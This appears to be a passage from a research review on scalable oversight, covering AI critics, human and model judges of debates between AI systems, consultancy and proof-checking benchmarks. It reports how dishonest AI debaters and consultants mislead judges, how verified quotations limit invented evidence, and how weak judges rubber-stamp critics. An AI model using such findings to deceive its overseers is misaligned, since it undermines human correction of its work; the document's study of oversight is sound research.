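The choice of errors in a test can also greatly change how well models appear to do. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models notice corrupted legal citations. The models caught nearly all of the easy errors, which cited the wrong case. When a citation in a court opinion named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage, they caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of the errors, depending on the model. They often accepted a wrong passage because it was on the same topic.

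Most planted errors are also confined to one place in the code. A contractor can change one line and describe what is wrong with it, but a natural mistake may involve several parts of a program that each look fine separately. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that are spread out in this way.

The biggest difference is that training has not selected planted errors for their ability to get past a judge. The contractors did check that a critic sometimes missed the bugs they planted. This mild form of selection makes CriticGPT's results more impressive, but it is much weaker than the selection from many rounds of training on a judge's approval.

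Making planted errors more realistic may not be enough for a skill to carry over to natural errors, though the evidence here concerns training rather than testing. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models to correct themselves by training them on artificial errors. The error generator could reproduce 95% to 99% of the errors the models made on their own, yet the training did not teach them to correct those errors.

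### Current models as critics

Models and the tools around them have improved a great deal since CriticGPT. OpenAI now uses a code reviewer that can read a whole repository and run code. In recent tests on long scientific and mathematical work, general-purpose models caught many errors but still missed a large share.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI models and two commercial review tools check the papers. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but adding different models did. This fits Han's point that checkers that miss the same errors add little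 to each other.

All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A critic that mainly looks for errors in the text has nothing to quote when the error is a missing statement.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, which caught 71 errors, and the eleven systems in the comparison made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers. Many of these comments may describe real problems in the original papers, but a person would have to read them to find out.

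*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports both false alarms and missed errors for a checker of published AI papers. People examined 316 problems that the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). These errors were natural rather than planted, so the result is good evidence that most of the problems it flags are real. The checker also caught 60% of 90 planted errors. Only this second test measures how much it misses, and it may do better or worse on natural errors.

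Mathematical proofs can avoid this problem, because experts can find the errors a model made naturally. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, with expert labels, for *AdvancedMathBench*. They kept proofs on which an AI checker had been inconsistent over repeated attempts, and dropped those that were easy to judge. Of the recent tests, this one probably comes closest to testing misleading errors, although they selected proofs for confusing an AI checker rather than a person.

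| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 96.4% |

GPT-5.5 therefore had a false acceptance rate of about 27%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had one of about 62%. GPT-5.5 was also stricter with valid proofs. It rejected about a fifth of them, nearly always for something minor, such as omitting a step that mathematicians usually leave out.

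The middle column matters for critique because a judge needs to know what is wrong, not just that something is wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) complain that oversight research has mostly checked whether judges reach the right verdict, and seldom whether they find the real flaw. They published expert-annotated solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban so that others could test this. In Kong and colleagues' results, the difference between reaching the right verdict and finding the real flaw is 18 percentage points for GPT-5.5. For those proofs, a person who read its critiques would get the right verdict with a wrong or incomplete explanation, and might overrule the verdict after checking.

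Kong and colleagues also found that a model can be good at avoiding a kind of error and still fail to notice it. GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs, but such errors made up 88% of the errors in the invalid proofs it accepted. Many of them show up only when the reader considers the whole argument, and planted one-line bugs do not represent errors of this kind.

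These figures are for models from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. How developers use a model also makes a large difference. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) finds that smaller open models are at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones at checking competition proofs, though up to 25% less consistent, and that specialized prompts can help some of them match the leading models. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that must verify each step separately and confirm any flaw before reporting it. This checker found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid research-level proofs and passed eight of eleven valid ones, while ordinary checkers missed the flaws and objected to sound proofs. The result is promising, but 21 proofs are far too few to settle the question.

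Training also helps. Kong and colleagues started with an open model of 35 billion parameters and rewarded it for agreeing with experts on both the verdict and the reason for it. The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. On 94 proofs held back from training, it rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, up from 51.6% for the original model, and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 80.0% and accepted 63.2% of the same proofs. None of these proofs came from a model trained against this checker.

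## People judging debates between AI systems

A debate, unlike a critique, includes an opponent who can rebut false claims. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether this makes people better judges. In the early experiments, the debaters were also people, because the language models of the time argued badly.

### Debates about short stories

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a QuALITY story write a convincing argument for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. Seeing both arguments did not improve the accuracy of judges who had not read the whole story.

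Because one argument per side leaves no room for rebuttal, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Sixteen judges had five minutes per verdict and could search the story. They always saw short excerpts chosen by the argument writers, and in half of the conditions they also saw the arguments. With excerpts alone, they chose the wrong answer 17.5% of the time and abstained 7.7% of the time. With arguments and counter-arguments, those rates were 20.7% and 7.1%. When the researchers changed the scoring so that abstaining scored better unless a judge was at least 75% sure, wrong choices fell to about 13%, with or without arguments. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

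These judges could look at the story, though, and had already been shown the most useful excerpts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge could not open the story. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debater and judge. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified as genuine. The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and could stop at any point. Each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

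Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Judges saw only 3.5% of the story in debates, so their accuracy did not come from reading most of the text. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers collected debates from February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed in between.

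The same experiment also tested GPT-4 as a debater, and in those sessions debate did not help judges. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already given and rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments. It was also bad at misleading judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. By comparison, dishonest human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions.

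In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) produced better debates between models. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and another model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge. Twenty-one people judged debates on 47 questions. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

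| Debaters | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |

If lies are harder to defend than to refute, judges should do better as debaters become more skilled. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and debaters of many strengths. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants became more persuasive. The results with human judges fit this pattern. Accuracy was higher in debate and lower in consultancy when people, rather than GPT-4, did the arguing. But those differences were not statistically significant, and the people and GPT-4 differed in more than skill.

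The dishonest debaters may also have been too weak to test debate fairly. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer, presumably because developers train chat models to be honest. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing the most plausible wrong answer and adjusting the instructions. A future model with a reason to mislead the judge would not concede.

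### What the quotations contributed

In Khan and colleagues' debates, as in the earlier ones with human debaters, software checked every quotation against the story, and the judges knew to trust only those it had verified. A debater could misinterpret a passage but could not pass off an invented one as genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell.

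They tried three versions of debate with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was lowest when the debaters could argue but not quote, because lying became easier. It was highest when they could quote but not argue, well above the standard version, which allowed both. So the debaters' arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Nobody seems to have repeated this test with human judges, but Parrish and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their judges became more accurate when given excerpts, but adding arguments didn't improve accuracy further.

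An opponent may still help the judge, because a dishonest consultant chooses what to quote. Human consultants quoted slightly more per round than human debaters did, but in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, about half of the wrong verdicts in consultancy came from sessions in which the judge never got the consultant to quote the decisive passage. An opponent has a strong reason to quote it. When judges went wrong in debates, the most common reason was that the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and Khan and colleagues found the same with model debaters. Debate about a story therefore seems to work largely by getting the right passages in front of the judge.

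Some of the mistakes look easy to prevent. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring one more round would deal with that. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. (These percentages come from only about two dozen wrong verdicts.)

For a program like `open_safe`, a test that the judge can run is the closest equivalent to a verified quotation, because neither debater can fake the result. Khan and colleagues expect useful debate to rest on evidence of this kind, such as trusted sources, data or simulations. They also note that a strong model may know things that no tool can easily confirm. For instance, a judge deciding whether a research plan is sensible may find little that either side can quote or run.

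### Judges who know what the model thinks

Judges in the story debates began with almost no opinion. In 91% of the 2023 sessions, the judge's starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%. An overseer at work usually starts out leaning toward the model's answer, because they have seen it and know that the model is usually right.

In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They gave a first guess, talked to a chatbot, and answered again. They knew that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option, which amounts to a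 one-round debate.

Talking to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by copying its answers. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the planned statistical tests showed no benefit from the arguments.

The results were different on the questions that the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight. Each of the 192 participants saw one such question, and only 72 reached the right answer. The false acceptance rate was therefore about 62%, counting a few people who may have ended up undecided. Even the 72 successes overstate how well people judged, because in 20 of them the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several of its replies.

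People who had read both arguments did better on these questions than people who had not (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result may also reflect a general loss of trust in the model rather than better judgment. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds people gave to the model's answer by about three if they had read both arguments and by about five if they had not. The researchers found no effect in a separate, planned test of whether the arguments helped people follow the model more when it was right than when it was wrong. But if people had only become more suspicious, they should have done worse where the model was right, and the researchers saw no such loss.

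The second experiment gave people far more time and let them check the model's claims. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Outside experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

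More troublingly, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, including when it was wrong. This held even for a group that earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. Someone who reads that `open_safe` is secure because `abspath` removes every `..` can look up `abspath`, find that it does, and become more convinced that the program is safe. Answers with misleading errors tend to contain many true statements, so this kind of research could easily make people more confident in those answers.

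Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as those with help, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Two others scored close to chance, and with scores this varied, ten people are too few for a reliable estimate of how the average person would do. But the two top scores raise the possibility that seeing the model's answer first held some good researchers back.

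Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment and found that, on the MMLU exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment (3.6 against 5.8). If participants had succeeded by questioning the model skilfully, longer conversations should have gone with better answers. The pattern fits a simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. The figures don't prove that people did this, since harder questions also lead to longer conversations, and the story questions showed no such pattern. But to the extent that people relied on this strategy, their advantage over the model alone will shrink as models come to know everything that the judge knows.

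A person's own knowledge seems to offer only limited protection against a single persuasive model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure, models were equally persuasive whether they argued for true or false claims. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only when the person was already confident of the truth. People gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and correct.

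### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. Their human experiments had 507 participants and covered ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Each participant first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. Roughly half held the false belief. They then chose between two narrower statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

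In one debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a pair of statements about American policy in the 1970s. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which limited an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. The debater defending the true statement brought up Concorde and the 1973 ban, and its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

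These debates had no source text or verified quotations, so the judge had only the two models' competing claims to go on. That makes the experiment a harder test than the story debates, and closer to how people would use debate without special tools. The questions still depended on single facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and no outside experts had checked the statements.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet average confidence rose more with consultancy (from 57% to 73%) than with debate (from 58% to 68%). After debate, accuracy on the narrower question rose from 20% to 44% among people who began with the false general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who began with the true one. Each of these groups had fewer than 50 people, and neither change was statistically significant on its own.

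The researchers also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because the group's final accuracy was almost the same as the main debate group's. But the result was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. It is unclear whether debate changes what people believe about a topic or only their answer to the question debated.

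#### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues then put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

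Most of this improvement comes from the debate itself, and the rest is roughly what we would expect from combining independent votes. Across the groups the researchers drew these votes from, about 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. If three such judges make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 63% of the time. But when judges are usually wrong, combining their votes in this way lowers accuracy. In panels where most members had started from the false general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time. Researchers have proposed juries to protect against debaters who exploit a judge's weaknesses, but votes can't correct a mistake that most of the jury shares.

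After the debate, some participants discussed it in small groups for a few minutes. Their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Voting separately without discussion takes less time and seems at least as good.

#### Controversial claims

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI debate aids assessment of controversial claims*, chose COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people hold much firmer views, and divided their judges into a mainstream and a skeptical group. They found that debate did better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues, who compare the two experiments, report a larger gain among their own human judges, but those judges started from a lower accuracy and so had more room to improve. The designs also differ, since each of Carro and colleagues' participants judged only one debate and could not learn from earlier ones.

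Both experiments used claims with a known correct answer, so they didn't test many of the questions people argue about most fiercely. On a question of values, researchers could measure whether a debate changes people's minds, but not whether it makes their judgments more accurate.

### How often debate misleads a judge who was right

Average accuracy can rise even when debate misleads many judges. For example, it rises if debate corrects twenty judges and misleads ten. Carro and colleagues recorded each person's answer before and after the debate, which shows how many people switched in each direction. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of people.

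| | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate, main group | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Debate, main group and the two discussion groups | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |

The last row adds people who read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone.

Consultants changed the minds of right and wrong judges about equally often. This would be expected if people tend to follow whichever side they hear, since the consultant argued for each side equally often. Debate corrected about a third of the judges who were wrong and misled a much smaller share of those who were right. This is the best evidence so far that an opponent helps people tell truth from falsehood without any verified evidence. The share of correct judges that debate misleads is less certain, because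 it was 11% in two of the groups and 26% in the third, although all three had done the same thing up to that point.

These rates also suggest when debate would stop being useful. Suppose a judge is right with probability a before the debate. Using the rates in the last row, the change in accuracy is

0.35 × (1 − a) − 0.16 × a

This is positive for a judge who starts at 50% but falls to zero at about 69%. Above that level, debate would mislead judges more often than it corrects them. The true threshold is probably higher, because people who know a subject are harder to mislead. In the main group, only 2 of the 29 judges who held the true general belief and began with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Even so, the calculation shows why a gain among judges who start near 50% is a poor guide to results with better-informed judges.

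Every debate in these experiments offers the judge one wrong answer, so every wrong verdict is a false acceptance. The false acceptance rate was 12% in Khan and colleagues' debates and 16% in the 2023 debates between people. Dishonest consultants in the 2023 study succeeded 40% of the time. The false acceptance rate was 42% in Carro and colleagues' main debate group, which had no quotations to rely on.

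An overseer could try to reduce these rates by acting only on confident verdicts, which works fairly well in debates with quotations. When Khan and colleagues dropped every verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. In the 2023 debates between people, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Confidence was a weaker guide in debates without quotations. When Carro and colleagues' judges reported confidence of 75 or more out of 100, they were right only 74% of the time and accepted a false statement the rest of the time.

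All these comparisons use assigned consultancy, which is easier to beat than open consultancy, where the model chooses its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly before reading any debate. A person who copied its answers would have done far better than the people who judged debates. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern leading model.

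But a judge who copies the model's answer is not overseeing it, so the relevant test is how well people judge debates on questions the model gets wrong when it answers freely. Only Recchia and colleagues reported human judges' results on such questions separately. The arguments for both answers helped those judges, but the list of things to look up did not.

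## Weaker models judging stronger ones

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a smaller model as the judge and a larger one as the debater. This setup is also realistic, because developers already use models to rate other models' work in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the experiments below, the models only follow instructions and don't learn from the verdicts.

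### Debate without hidden text

Early tests of debate between models mostly used QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which included school mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

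Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task, but it did not always beat a judge answering alone. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, although giving the judge the text helped more. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone. The Gemini 1.5 Pro result is not very informative because the model was judging debates between copies of itself, with no capability gap. For GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate brought a small benefit or none.

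They also sorted the sessions by which answer Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen itself. On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, it chose correctly 84% of the time. In open consultancy, judges mostly accepted its choice, whether right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected far more of its wrong choices but also more of its right ones. For the strongest judge, these effects roughly cancelled out on these tasks, so average accuracy was about the same in both formats. Debate is still preferable if the main concern is accepting wrong answers.

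Three rounds of debate were no better than one. Stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy slightly, but mostly on tasks where the judge relied on them for information from a text it couldn't see. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering tended to make them less accurate, if it had any effect. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then follow their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

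### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested stronger models with proposer-critic debate. One model writes a solution to a problem, and a second copy of the model acts as critic and decides whether to agree. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. Neither side has to defend an answer it considers wrong, and the judge can see the whole problem and solution. The baseline is open consultancy.

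The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid. The capability gap between debater and judge was much wider on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On the programming problems, the strongest debater solved 73.7% and its judge solved 65.2%.

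Elasky and colleagues compare judges by macro-F1. One half of it measures how well a judge picks out wrong answers:

F1 for wrong answers = 2 × wrong answers rejected / (2 × wrong answers rejected + wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected)

The other half does the same for right answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. In the earlier example of 950 right programs and 50 wrong ones, the judge that passes everything is 95% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.49. The judge that catches 40 of the 50 wrong ones is 99% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.94.

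Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added three pairings on mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for all eight pairings.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
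| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the three gains came from a Qwen3.5-35B judge with instructions to distrust the author's defence and trace the program itself. With simpler instructions, the judge did much better in consultancy, and the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable, so they report gains of 7 to 16 points.

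Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three pairings where debate helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers, most of which were right. As a share of wrong answers, they fell from roughly 49% to 22% for Gemini, 70% to 47% for Opus and 61% to 33% for Qwen. That is a large improvement, but even with a critic, the judges accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers.

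On logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected correct solutions in 10.8% of all cases when it saw only an answer. Adding an explanation from the solution's author cut this to 0.8% but raised false acceptances from 13.3% to 18.3%. The explanation made correct solutions easier to recognize, but it also made wrong ones more convincing. Adding a critic lowered false acceptances to 8.3% without bringing back the wrongful rejections.

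On mathematics, every judge did worse with consultancy than when it saw only the answer, so comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better than it is. Debate beat consultancy significantly in two of the three mathematics pairings, and these are two of the five gains that Elasky and colleagues report across all eight pairings. But a developer who uses a model as a judge would normally show it only the answer. Compared with that baseline, full debate is ahead by about five points or more in only four of the eight pairings, and it is behind by five in one.

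A reader of the update objected that a judge can score higher on macro-F1 by accepting and rejecting in more equal numbers, even at random. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the Qwen code pairing. Random guessing at the judge's acceptance rates in debate and consultancy would produce a gap of only about one point, compared with the actual gap of 14. They also reported that plain accuracy rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three code and logic pairings that improved, and by 2.5 and 5.0 points in the two mathematics pairings.

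Faulty answer keys can distort such results much more. In an earlier experiment by the same team on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate seemed to raise the false acceptance rate to 90%, compared with 30% for a judge that saw only the answer. Many of the supposed false acceptances came from ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. One task asked for a series matching the number of days from a start date to an end date, inclusive. The natural count from January 1 to January 10 is ten days, but the test required nine. When Elasky and colleagues had models review all 1,140 tasks, the models flagged problems in 57% of them.

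### What the critic and the judge must do

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer. In the two code pairings where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. In all five code and logic pairings, including these two, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

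An extra test supports the explanation that a judge needs a critic less when it can find the flaws alone. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, the judge's macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 69 to about 81. In debate it stayed at about 83 or 84, so the gain from debate fell to 3.3 points. When they also used the simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

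The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just repeat them. One programming problem asks for a tree of n connected points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program only rejected totals below n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge made up its own test, three points with a total of 3, which the program would accept even though the smallest possible total for three points is 5.

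In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly dismissed a similar objection. The critic had correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when the input was 0. The judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program treats 0 as a special case, although the code doesn't do this. It then accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common each behavior was, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and label whether the judge had done any checking of its own. No person verified these labels. In full debates, the judges in the three successful pairings had done some checking in 91% to 100% of cases. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure was 82% in consultancy and 31% in debate. For Qwen3-4B, it was 67% in consultancy and 53% in debate.

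The later update makes the judges' checking look less impressive. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 and 0, so this one did some checking, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of what judges do is "rubber stamping". Their data from the first five pairings support this suspicion. In the three where debate helped, the critics' verdicts were right about 89%, 91% and 78% of the time, compared with 88%, 92% and 81% for the judges' verdicts after the debate. Adopting the critic's verdict without a judge would have worked about as well.

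That may be acceptable when the critic is honest, but critics can be wrong and still sound convincing. On code, critics objected to correct solutions in 3.0% to 10.7% of all cases, often because they traced the program incorrectly. They almost never did this on the logic puzzles, where invented violations are less plausible because the judge can check them against the examples. The critic is also a copy of the model that wrote the solution, and the judge comes from the same family, so all three may overlook the same errors.

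Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The conditions also can't be separated from overall ability, since the weaker models mostly failed both conditions. The researchers suggest using the conditions as a check before deployment. A developer would measure whether the critic outperforms the judge on a small set of labeled answers. If it doesn't, adding a debate is unlikely to help.

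### One critique instead of a debate

In the successful code and logic pairings, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges that saw only the solution and this critique gave the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, with about half as much text to read. Elasky and colleagues tried using a second consultant instead in two code pairings, which made no significant difference in one and lowered macro-F1 in the other.

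Extra rounds may add so little because nothing forces the debaters to narrow the dispute. In Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, each exchange halves the range in question until the judge can settle the dispute with one easy test. In a free-form debate, each side can make any argument, including one it has already made. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such debates can achieve.

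The reader who objected to macro-F1 also doubted that this was adversarial debate and called it a "scaffolded grader", meaning a model judge with some extra steps. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format, in which the critic is free to agree, is not adversarial. Their results are therefore good evidence about critique of a model's natural errors, but they don't test what happens when one side tries to deceive the judge.

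Average accuracy is a poor guide to that question, because a judge who believes everything a fairly truthful model argues will usually be right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore propose measuring how much better off a model is if it argues for the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the model's answer when the model argues for the true answer, and p_false is the probability when it argues for the false one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate sessions. A judge who believes everything assigns 1 in both cases and scores zero, so the model does as well by lying as by being honest.

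Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and three stronger models as the arguers, some of which had a calculator. Their variant of the score is twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it runs from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Score |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
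| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate rewarded honesty the most, but the judge alone rewarded it nearly as much. Consultancy did very badly. The main difference between consultancy and the single argument is that the judge can ask questions, so the conversation seems to have given a dishonest model more chances to persuade. The experiment used only one judge and easy questions, so it mainly shows how to use the score.

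### Checking only a few claims

A judge with little time may be able to check only a few of the debaters' claims. One experiment from April 2026 suggests that this can be worse than checking none. It used 106 questions about three fictional worlds, each with a page-length description. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B could see the description and debated each question for three rounds, one honestly and one dishonestly. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, could not see the description. It could ask another model a limited number of times whether the text supported a claim, and that model answered yes, no or "not addressed".

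| Checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

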